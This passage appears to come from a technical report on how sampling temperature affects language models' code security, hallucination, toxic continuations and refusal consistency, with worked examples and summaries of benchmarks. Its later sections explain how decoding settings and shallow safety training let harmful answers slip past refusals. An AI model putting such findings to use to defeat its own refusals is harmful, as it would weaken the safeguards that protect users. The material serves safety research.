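The choice of measure can even reverse the models' ranking. In tests by Siddiq and colleagues, averaged over all temperatures, 54.0% of Gemini's programs passed the functional tests and 16.8% were also secure, compared with 14.0% and 6.2% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Gemini therefore wrote more programs that were both working and secure, but also far more that worked and could be attacked (37.2% compared with 7.8%). A developer is more likely to notice and discard a program that fails its tests than one that works but has a security flaw.

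Lee and colleagues require programs to compile, which is easier than passing functional tests, but compilation may still explain much of their result. Over all six temperatures, the smallest model, CodeGen2-1B, wrote 486 programs, of which 196 did not compile and only 30 compiled but failed the security scan. Its secure rate rose from 42.0% at T = 0 to 72.8% at T = 1, probably in large part because more of its programs compiled. Repetition loops are a common failure under greedy decoding, and a program caught in one may well not compile.

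The researchers say that the effect remains after they control for compilation, but their published results by temperature don't separate the effect from compilation. They inspected 200 programs written at T = 1 and judged that 94.5% did the task in the prompt. That result is reassuring about high temperatures, but it doesn't explain why the same models did so badly at T = 0.

The data are also inconsistent for CodeGen2-16B after one kind of fine-tuning. The six temperature results average 71.4%, but the overall figure, which should come from the same 486 programs, is 80.86%. The gap is too small to explain an average rise of 34 points, but it is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

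### Different models and different flaws

The models also differ in how they were trained. Many of the models Lee and colleagues tested are older and were trained mainly to continue code. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash are post-trained assistants that give a narrower range of answers, so temperature changes their output less. This fits the much smaller effects reported by Flood and by Siddiq and colleagues. The result from Huang and colleagues concerns a single model that they had modified to avoid vulnerabilities, and they did not publish the same comparison for the original model.

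The effect of temperature also depends on the type of flaw. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, higher temperatures improved the results by an average of 42.1 points for injection flaws, in which a program mistakes an attacker's input for commands, and by 19.8 points for passwords written directly into the code. Injection often depends on a local choice between two ways of writing the same operation. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a program must list the files in a folder that a user names. The model writes code that inserts the name into a line of text and sends that line to the operating system, which would also run any command hidden in the name. The secure version passes the name as a separate item in a list. The two versions diverge at a single token, a quotation mark or a bracket, so temperature can directly change how often the model writes the secure one.

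Other flaws are omissions. Flood reports that 98.8% of the programs that needed a limit on repeated requests, a basic defence against overload and password guessing, did not have an adequate one. Moderate changes in temperature will do little when nearly every completion lacks this protection.

### Common and rare secure code

Lee and colleagues explain their results by arguing that low temperatures reproduce insecure patterns from the training data, while higher ones let the model produce secure alternatives. Huang and colleagues explain theirs in the opposite way, arguing that high temperatures make the model produce unlikely continuations, which are often vulnerable. Both can be right, because under the covariance rule the effect of sharpening depends on whether the secure version is more probable for a given prompt.

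A program usually contains several such choices. Suppose a program is secure only if the model makes three independent choices correctly, each with probability 0.8 at T = 1. The program is then secure 51% of the time at T = 1, 83% at T = 0.5 and 30% at T = 2. If the secure option for one of the three choices instead has a probability of 0.2 at T = 1, the program is secure 13% of the time at T = 1, 5% at T = 0.5 and 15% at T = 2.

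Greedy decoding would always produce a secure program in the first case and never in the second. Raising the temperature helps only a little in the second case, because it makes the rare secure option more likely but also causes more mistakes in the other two choices. A benchmark that mixes both kinds of program could show almost no average change, even if temperature strongly affects individual prompts.

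The DeepGuard result fits the first case. The method had already made secure code the usual outcome, and even at T = 0.8, 88.79% of correct programs were secure. Lee and colleagues offer evidence for the second case, from 1,000 samples per temperature setting. Secure ways of calling software libraries that occur in less than 5% of the training data made up 12.4% of such patterns at T = 0 and 28.7% at high temperatures. They also found that more varied code tended to be more secure, with a correlation of 0.73. This doesn't show that variety is the cause, because variety rises with temperature and would correlate with anything else that improves with temperature.

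Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned models provide a better test. One of their tuning methods, prompt-tuning, leaves the model unchanged and learns a set of numbers to place before every prompt. They trained these numbers on about 140,000 programs that had passed their security checks. Training on secure code should make the secure version more common, so the tuned models should do better than the originals at T = 0 and gain less from a higher temperature.

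| Average of eight models | T = 0 | T = 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33.3% | 67.6% | 34.2 points |
| Prompt-tuned | 29.9% | 82.7% | 52.8 points |

Instead, prompt-tuning lowered the secure rate at T = 0 in six of the eight models and raised it at T = 1 in all eight. The rarity of secure code can't easily explain this pattern. A problem specific to greedy decoding, such as repetition or programs that don't compile, seems more likely, but only compilation rates at each temperature could confirm it. The study is therefore weak evidence that a deployed assistant would write safer code at T = 1.

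Models still have trouble producing secure code that is rare. When Siddiq and colleagues asked three models to repair vulnerable programs, none of the repairs that required replacing a dangerous function with a safe one succeeded. The models usually kept the dangerous function and added a superficial check. When explicitly allowed to make changes that could break other code, GPT-4o-mini removed 35% of these vulnerabilities and Gemini removed 42%, but the result was both secure and working in at most 4.62% of cases. Changing the request made these two models much more likely to use the safe function. Pearce and colleagues had achieved the same effect by adding an example of safe code to the file.

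### Differences from one run to the next

Average scores can hide large changes on individual prompts. In the repeated runs at T = 1, Flood found that 13.8% of the tests switched between full marks and zero. Given the same prompt, for instance, a model would write code that reads XML files, a common data format, with the settings that block a known attack in one run and without them in another.

Flood suggests temperature 0 as one way for companies to get consistent results. It removes most of this variation, but the version the model then produces may be the vulnerable one. If so, every programmer who enters that prompt receives the same flaw, and asking again will not produce the secure one. At a higher temperature, some of them would receive the secure version, but they would need a scanner or tests to know which one they had.

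## False statements: likely guesses and temperature

Common advice for factual questions is to set the temperature to 0, so that the model doesn't pick a wrong answer by chance. This works when the true answer is the most probable one, but if a false answer is the most probable, the model gives it every time. When the model has no information, temperature 0 only determines which guess it makes.

### Three questions worked by hand

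Suppose someone asks a model for three facts. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each possible answer be a single token, so temperature acts on whole answers.

Suppose a user asks a model three questions. The first is when a small railway bridge opened. The model gives the right year a probability of 0.6 and forty wrong years 0.01 each. The second is the capital of Australia. Sydney, a common mistake, has probability 0.5. Canberra, the right answer, has 0.3, and twenty other cities have 0.01 each. The third is the birthday of a private person about whom the model has no information, so each of 365 dates has probability 1/365. The table shows the chance of a right answer.

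| Question | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge (scattered errors) | 100% | 99% | 60% | 16% |
| Capital (misconception) | 0% | 26% | 30% | 17% |
| Birthday (no knowledge) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A lower temperature is always better in the bridge example. Greedy decoding always gets the capital wrong, and raising the temperature lifts the chance of "Canberra" to at most about 31%, near T = 0.8. Lower temperatures favour Sydney, and higher ones spread probability over the twenty other cities. No temperature helps with the birthday, because the probabilities contain no information about the date.

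Temperature does affect whether a user can tell that the model is guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would distrust them, and semantic entropy relies on the same kind of disagreement. Greedy decoding would have given the same date all three times.

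### Why models guess

A calibrated base model has to make some errors of this kind. Kalai and Vempala proved an early version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that receive a prompt and can reply "I don't know". They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and assume that the training text contains no errors. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is then at least

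s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess those.

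Suppose 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once, and N is 100 million. A date has 364 wrong alternatives, so the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.18 − δ. A well-known birthday such as Einstein's appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong.

The theorem is about errors in text sampled from the model's own distribution, at T = 1. It doesn't show that lower temperatures must produce as many errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that never errs cannot be calibrated, and sharpening the distribution with a lower temperature is one way to lose calibration.

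Lowering the temperature could reduce false statements when the model has the option of declining to answer. Suppose the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.1 and divides the rest equally among the 365 dates. Plain sampling gives a wrong date about 90% of the time. But each date has a probability of only about 0.0025, so greedy decoding always chooses "I don't know", and sampling at T = 0.5 chooses it 82% of the time.

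This benefit depends on how the answers are worded. If every date follows the same opening, such as "The birthday is", that opening has a probability of 0.9, so greedy decoding chooses it and the model has to complete the sentence with a date.

Post-training could make "I don't know" more probable, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. On these benchmarks, a model that guesses a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than it would earn by declining.

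They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing a birthday loses 2.99 points on average. If the model's probabilities are accurate estimates, a threshold of 0.55 would keep the right year for the bridge and reject "Sydney". Temperature can't do this, because it only shifts probability between answers and doesn't set a minimum confidence for the best one.

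### Misconceptions and confident errors

Australia's capital is an example of an error that a model copies from people. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, measures how often models repeat human falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite it as evidence that models reproduce mistakes from their training text. They add that post-training reduces some of these mistakes, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training changes which answer is most probable, as it did for refusals in the five-answer example.

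Researchers disagree about whether a higher temperature makes false statements more or less common. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists greedy search, beam search and low temperature among the causes of hallucination, because they reinforce the associations the model has learned, including wrong ones. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) associates a temperature of 1 with a greater risk of drifting from the facts in a supplied text. The survey's argument fits the question about the capital, and the warning about a temperature of 1 fits the question about the bridge.

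Errors that a model makes confidently seem to persist through most changes in temperature. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) selected such errors and drew ten new samples for each. At temperatures up to 0.5, more than 82% of the samples repeated the same false answer. At T = 0.7, 68.4% of the samples from a Mistral model and 72.3% of those from a Qwen model still did, and fewer than 7.1% contained the right answer. At T = 1, the false answer became less common, but incoherent text replaced it more often than the right answer did. Because the experiment started from confident errors, it does not measure how common they are, but it suggests that the right answer in such cases is usually much less probable than Canberra is in the example.

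A model can make a confident error even when it has the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with 7 to 27 billion parameters in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly both under greedy decoding and in repeated samples at T = 0.5, and put them into a longer prompt. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student who is less able than his friend tries to pass a test. With the longer prompts, some of the answers became wrong under greedy decoding.

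The researchers measured certainty in three ways, one of which was the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still scored above it. Post-training made the problem worse. On the child's questions, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the post-trained version.

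For post-trained Mistral on one set of trivia, the confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random selections of its errors, so these errors were not random. The prompt about Bob is a weak test of honesty because a struggling student could plausibly write a wrong answer, but wrong answers to the child's request are harder to explain that way.

Simhi and colleagues excluded misconceptions, where the model's usual answer is false. They showed that a few sentences of context can turn a question like the one about the bridge into one like the one about the capital. At temperature 0, the model reliably gave the right answer under the original prompt but gave a wrong one under the new prompt. Surrounding code had a similar effect on Copilot's suggestions.

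### A study of 172 billion tokens

Companies often use models to answer questions about their own documents, where either the prompt contains the right answer or there isn't one. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models with 1 to 480 billion parameters on this task. Public tests such as TruthfulQA can leak into training data, so Roig used invented facts. A program filled a database with fictional entities and used templates to write documents from it, so the correct answer to every question was known and no other model had to judge the replies.

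Some questions asked for a fact from a single document, and others required combining several, for example to count or compare things. The rest were trap questions, which asked about an entity that appeared in none of the documents or a detail that a document left out. Any specific answer about a missing entity is a fabrication.

All 35 models answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents. Of these, 26 also answered questions about 128,000 tokens, and 11 about 200,000. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1) on up to three makes of hardware. The 4,264 runs used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input.

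This produced 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The table shows how often T = 0 gave the best result in a combination and how often one of the three higher temperatures did.

| Measure | T = 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Single-document and trap questions together | 49 | 41 |
| Single-document questions | 42 | 48 |
| Fabrication (lower is better) | 42 | 48 |
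| Questions that combine documents | 51 | 39 |

A temperature above 0 had the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of the 90 combinations, so Roig concludes that setting it to 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

### How many wins chance would produce

That conclusion compares one setting with the best of three others. If temperature had no effect and all four settings were equally noisy, each would do best in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, or 22.5, give or take about four. T = 0 did best in 42 on fabrication, nearly twice as many, so by this comparison the count favours T = 0.

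But a quarter may be too low a standard, because averages at T = 0 are noisier than those at higher temperatures. Eight runs at T = 0 largely repeat one another, so their average is hardly more precise than a single run. At higher temperatures the runs differ, so averaging them cancels some of the noise. A noisier setting comes first more often by luck, and also last more often. If the eight runs at T = 0 were identical, and single runs were equally noisy at every temperature, T = 0 would come first 39% of the time (about 35 of 90) with no real effect.

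The real figure is probably between 22.5 and 35, since even T = 0 gave slightly different results on different machines. For one large Qwen model, the fabrication rate was 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type. The 54 wins on overall accuracy are well above this range, so T = 0 probably makes answers to this test slightly more accurate. The 42 wins on fabrication are only a little above the top of it. Many of the 90 combinations repeat the same model on different hardware or with longer documents, so the count is less informative than 90 independent tests would be. The 42 wins are only weak evidence that T = 0 reduces fabrication, and they give no good reason to believe that it increases it.

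The differences were small in either case. With 32,000 tokens of documents, a model's accuracy typically differed by about two percentage points between its best and worst temperatures. The best temperature was often not T = 0, although Roig later describes the gap as an accuracy advantage for T = 0. Some of the gap is also noise. Moving a model to a different make of hardware changed its accuracy by 0.58 points on average, and noise of that size alone would produce a gap of about one point among four equally good temperatures.

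A more direct check is to compare each model's fabrication rate at its most accurate temperature with its rate at whichever temperature and hardware produced the least fabrication. Roig reports both. With the shortest documents, the median difference is 0.2 percentage points. The largest is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B, which still made up answers to 49.5% of the trap questions at the setting where it fabricated least. Choosing the temperature for accuracy would therefore usually have kept fabrication close to its lowest rate.

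### Loops at temperature 0

Temperature had a much clearer effect on replies that never finished. Roig counted a reply as a loop if it reached the maximum output length. Most models had almost no loops with 32,000 tokens of documents. Loops became more common with longer documents, and almost every affected model had the most at T = 0, where decoding has no random choices that could break a repeating pattern.

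| Model | Document length (tokens) | Loops at T = 0 | Loops at T = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 2.05% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 200,000 | 13.29% | 8.44% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 200,000 | 4.80% | 1.82% | 2.6 |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 0.14% | 34.4 |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 0.05% | 48.1 |

GLM 4.7 has the largest ratio, at 48, but the difference is only 2.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B has a much smaller ratio but loses 12 points. Roig estimates that even GLM 4.7's low rate of 0.29% at 128,000 tokens would cause about 640 failed queries a month for 1,000 users who each ask ten questions a working day.

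For a model that often loops on long documents, this drawback can easily outweigh an accuracy gain of a point or two. Roig suggests T = 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. This helps little on short documents, because loops there are rare at any temperature.

### Citations, clinical prompts and résumés

The models in Roig's study were given the documents. In *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), models answer from memory and cite their sources in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. For the first three subjects, a judging system extracts individual claims, looks up the cited source and reads its full text where possible. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge looks for packages and functions invented by the model.

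Most of the tests used T = 0, but Fan and colleagues repeated them at other temperatures for two models. GLM-4.7's average hallucination rate was 77.1% at T = 0, 77.2% at T = 0.6 and 77.5% at T = 1. Claude Opus 4.5's was 60.0% at T = 0 and 59.6% at T = 1. The rates for individual subjects varied more, but in no consistent direction. On legal questions, for example, GLM-4.7 had its lowest rate at T = 0.6 and its highest at T = 1.

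As in the tests on code, a stable average could hide opposite changes on individual questions. If 43% of the questions were like the one about the bridge and 57% like the one about the capital, greedy decoding and plain sampling would both score 43%. Alternatively, temperature may have little effect because of post-training.

In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about artworks and papers that didn't exist, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. They suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to make a guess look worthwhile. The birthday example, in which the model has no information, may therefore be easier for a real model to recognise than one in which it has a little.

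A bad guess can also be repeated. Depending on the model, between about 4% and 20% of the incorrect references about research papers in the first turn reappeared later in the conversation. Greedy decoding can't undo such an error, because the false reference is now part of the prompt and makes its own repetition more likely.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, put made-up details into clinical prompts and checked whether models accepted or elaborated on them. The models did so in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompting method. A prompt designed to prevent the error lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, while changing the temperature made no significant difference. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* warns that one misleading phrase can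 produce a confident wrong answer. When a prompt treats an invented detail as real, an explanation of that detail is a likely continuation, so choosing more probable text offers little protection.

A small experiment on résumés suggests that the better temperature can depend on the instructions. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 synthetic résumés to suit job advertisements. Most of the errors they detected were cloud services that the model added to a job where the person hadn't used them, such as Microsoft products in a job that involved only Amazon's. Without safeguards, there were 2.48 errors per résumé at T = 0 and 1.80 at T = 1. With safeguards, which included explicit instructions not to invent anything and automatic checks, there were 0.12 at T = 0 and 0.24 at T = 1.

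The reversal makes sense under the covariance rule. Copying a keyword from the advertisement may be the likely continuation until the instructions forbid it, and then obeying them becomes more likely. But the number of errors varied so much between résumés that both differences could easily be due to chance.

Temperature matters for some models. In tests of answers about supplied texts, *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* found that most models' scores for similarity to the correct answer changed by no more than 0.01 to 0.02 between T = 0 and T = 1. Falcon-7B, an older model, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. Based on the bridge example, we would expect a drop like this from a model that usually ranks the right answer first but gives a lot of probability to scattered errors.

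### Decoding methods designed for facts

In 2022, Nayeon Lee and colleagues tried to reduce such errors without making the whole text repetitive. They argued that randomness does more harm late in a sentence, where earlier words have narrowed down what can truthfully follow, than at its start. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, is a version of top-p that becomes stricter with each token:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

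Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is a number below 1 that sets how fast the threshold falls, and ω is the threshold's minimum. The threshold resets to p at the start of each sentence. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.90 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth, 0.35 for the tenth, and 0.30 from the twelfth on.

If the year the bridge opened comes at the end of a long sentence, a threshold of 0.30 leaves only the right year. In a similar sentence about Australia's capital, it leaves only Sydney, which is wrong. Factual-nucleus sampling therefore keeps some variety in how sentences begin, but for facts that come late in a sentence it works much like greedy decoding and also tends to repeat common misconceptions.

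Later methods used other information from inside the model. DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the next-token probabilities implied by an early layer of the network with those from the final layer, and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two. In principle, it could choose Canberra even though Sydney is more probable, if Canberra gained more between the layers. DoLa thus drops factual-nucleus sampling's assumption that the most probable token is the best one.

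### Temperature compared with the choice of model

The table compares the effect of temperature with other differences in the same studies. All figures are percentage points.

| Study | Measure | Temperature | Best and worst model | Another change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roig | accuracy, 32,000 tokens | about 2 (median gap between best and worst setting) | 72.6 | 10.4 lower with 128,000 tokens (median) |
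| Fan and colleagues | hallucination rate | 0.4 for each of two models | 31.3 without web search | 29.8 lower with web search (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Omar and colleagues | false details accepted | no significant effect | up to 32, including differences between prompts | 22 lower with a cautionary prompt |

The gap between models depends partly on which ones a study includes. Roig's weakest model has only one billion parameters, and few companies would consider it for this work. The five most accurate models differ by 3.5 points, which is not much more than the typical effect of temperature. Someone who has already narrowed the choice to the best few models could reasonably test temperature as well as model.

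Fabrication rates still differ widely among models that are about equally good at finding facts. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B answered 91.5% and 90.2% of the single-document questions correctly at their best settings, but GLM fabricated answers to 3.4% of the trap questions and Llama to 49.5%. Roig attributes such gaps mainly to training, because models in the same family tended to have similar rates whatever their size.

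A low rate of made-up answers may rise as the documents get longer. GLM 4.6's lowest rate across the four temperatures was 7% of the trap questions with 32,000 tokens of documents, 14% with 128,000 and about 70% with 200,000.

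## Toxic text and refusals at different temperatures

Early language models weren't trained to refuse requests, so researchers tested their safety by giving them half a sentence and checking whether they finished it with insults or slurs. Tests of post-trained assistants more often use harmful requests and count how many the model refuses. In both kinds of test, some popular measures get worse as a model's answers become more varied, even if the average answer is no more harmful.

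### Toxic continuations from base models

The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts come from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from these pages with Perspective API, drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale and cut each sentence in half. The first halves became the prompts, about 22,000 of them toxic and 77,000 not. GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL generated 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, at a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9. The researchers tested CTRL, which can imitate different kinds of source, in the styles of web text and Wikipedia.

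| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, other prompts | At least one toxic text, toxic prompts | At least one toxic text, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, web | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

These figures describe the worst of 25 texts, and a typical text is much milder. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's 48% would mean each text had a 2.6% chance of being toxic. The true average must be somewhat higher because some prompts are riskier than others.

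Sampling more texts raises the expected maximum toxicity. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, this was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100, with the same settings. Most of the models produced at least one text that scored above 0.9 within 1,000 unprompted samples.

Variety between texts has a similar effect. Suppose that under greedy decoding, one prompt in eight produces a text that scores 0.9 and the other seven produce texts that score 0.1. At a higher temperature, every prompt produces the 0.9 text one time in eight and the 0.1 text otherwise. The average score is 0.2 in both cases. But the expected maximum over 25 texts from each prompt is 0.2 under greedy decoding, where all 25 are the same, and 0.87 at the higher temperature.

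Gehman and colleagues used only one temperature, so their results can't show whether a lower one would have made the text less toxic. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, ran GPT-2 Large at T = 0.1 while testing a way to steer models away from toxic text. They used the benchmark's 1,199 "challenging" prompts. Gehman and colleagues had singled these out because every model in the table above wrote at least one continuation of each that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity.

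With three texts per prompt, the average maximum was 0.591. It can't be compared directly with the maxima in the table, which come from 25 texts per prompt and a much wider set of prompts. The average score, 0.495, is more informative, and 63.9% of the prompts produced at least one toxic text in three attempts. At a setting close to greedy decoding, the likely continuation of these prompts was often toxic.

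The prompts help to explain this. Many were already toxic, and some harmless ones ended in an opening quotation mark or in words such as "full of", which an obscenity often completes. Toxic text is otherwise fairly rare, with 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training data scored as toxic. A lower temperature should therefore make toxic text rarer after a neutral prompt, but it can make toxic text more common after prompts like these.

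### How post-training makes refusal likely

Post-training can make a refusal the likely response to a harmful request, and much of the change occurs in the first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a post-trained Gemma model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

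Qi and colleagues then gave the base versions of these models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal and had them complete the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model labeled harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

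The post-trained versions gave harmful answers in 0% and 2.1% of cases without being given an opening. A base model can therefore look almost as safe as a post-trained one if its answer starts with the right five words. It has already learned from ordinary text that someone who opens by declining usually doesn't go on to help. Post-training can get most of the benefit by making that opening more likely and leaving the rest of the distribution largely unchanged.

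Qi and colleagues compared the base and post-trained models' token probabilities along a set of harmful answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. They suggest that the training process encourages this pattern. People who write example answers rarely start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. During reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the start of a harmful answer, so the reward model can rarely penalise what would follow.

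Models that reliably refused under default settings have failed to refuse under other decoding settings, and Qi and colleagues consider this shallow training a likely cause. They made models more robust by training them on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe answers between their 20th and 100th tokens averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under a standard method.

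Refusals also tend to begin with the same words. Of 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to harmful requests under greedy decoding, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I" (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Refusal-Gated Decoding*). In the five-answer example from the first section, no single refusal was the most likely answer because three wordings split the probability of refusing. When refusals share an opening, their probability isn't split at the start of the answer, where a split matters most for greedy decoding.

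### A refusing opening at 0.95

Suppose the first token begins either a refusal or a harmful answer, and the rest of the text follows from it. The refusing token has a probability of 0.95 for one request and 0.40 for another, borderline request. The table shows the chance of a harmful answer.

| Decoding | Refusal at 0.95 | Refusal at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.3% | 69% |
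| T = 1 | 5% | 60% |
| T = 2 | 19% | 55% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0% | 60% |

At T = 0.5, for example, the probability of the alternative to the refusing token in the first request is 0.05²/(0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.3%. Under top-p 0.9, the refusing token reaches the threshold alone, so the program removes the alternative. The same mechanism locks a model into a repetition loop, but the result here is better. If the program applies temperature before top-p, the alternative becomes possible again above about T = 1.34, where the refusing token's probability falls below 0.9.

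For the borderline request, by contrast, greedy decoding always gives the harmful answer, and a higher temperature makes a refusal slightly more likely. Top-p 0.9 makes no difference because it keeps both tokens.

High temperatures threaten refusals more when there are many alternatives. If the remaining 5% is split among fifty tokens with a probability of 0.1% each, T = 2 raises their combined share to 62%, compared with 19% for a single alternative. But few of those fifty openings would lead to useful help with the request. Most would probably lead to nonsense, a vague reply or a differently worded refusal.

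A model that can still refuse after a harmful opening is also much safer than the table suggests. Suppose that at T = 1, the next token after that opening has a 0.8 probability of turning the answer into a refusal. The chance of a harmful answer to the first request is then 1% at T = 1, 0.02% at T = 0.5 and 6% at T = 2.

Real models seem to recover in this way. When Howard and colleagues sampled from Qwen2.5-7B at T = 2, 43% of the samples departed from the greedy refusal within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. Yet in their main test on the same benchmark, 93.4% of the model's answers at T = 2 were still refusals, so most samples with an unfamiliar opening must have refused later or in different words.

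### Answers that change from run to run

At ordinary temperatures, sampling mainly makes refusals less consistent. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four post-trained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperatures, without truncation. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full help.

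Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across their 20 answers. The table shows the percentage that did so within the five answers at a single temperature.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | Rise from T = 0 to T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 18.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 13.6 points |
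| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 7.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 6.4 points |

The changes at T = 0 have two sources. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token ranks first, and Qwen2.5 gave identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of the prompts. Claude, the judge, was also inconsistent, giving different labels in 9 of the 154 cases where Qwen2.5's five answers were identical. For Llama this happened in only 1 of 643 cases, so judging errors explain little of its rise from 5.1% to 23.6%.

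Many of the changes were between a refusal and partial help. The average share of prompts whose label changed over the 20 answers falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as full help. Larsen also found that changes were most common where the model's rules seem least clear. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label for 89% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted text, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

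Larsen's stability score for a prompt is the share of its answers that carry the most common label. The average score, computed separately at each temperature, fell from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1. The score doesn't measure safety, since a model that gave full help every time would score 1.

Full help was least common at T = 1, at 3.0% of answers, compared with an average of about 6% over all temperatures, according to the published label counts. Larsen warns that answers at T = 1 may have been less coherent and so less useful to someone seeking harm. Some answers may also have moved from full to partial help. The figure is therefore weak evidence that T = 1 is safer, but it does not support the idea that more random answers are more harmful on average.

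The two results are compatible because sampling can spread the same average rate of harm over more prompts, as in the first section's example of 100 prompts.

Single tests are also less dependable at higher temperatures, for the same reason. For Llama, one answer matched the majority of five answers at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% of the time at T = 1. A developer who tests each prompt once at T = 0 and deploys the model at T = 1 gets a repeatable result, but for a different temperature from the one users get.

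### Two measures that favour greedy decoding

Two other groups concluded that safety falls as temperature rises. In *S-EVAL*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models from the Qwen and Llama 2 families at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The share of safe answers declined gradually as temperature or top-p increased. Raising top-k lowered the share at first, then made little further difference.

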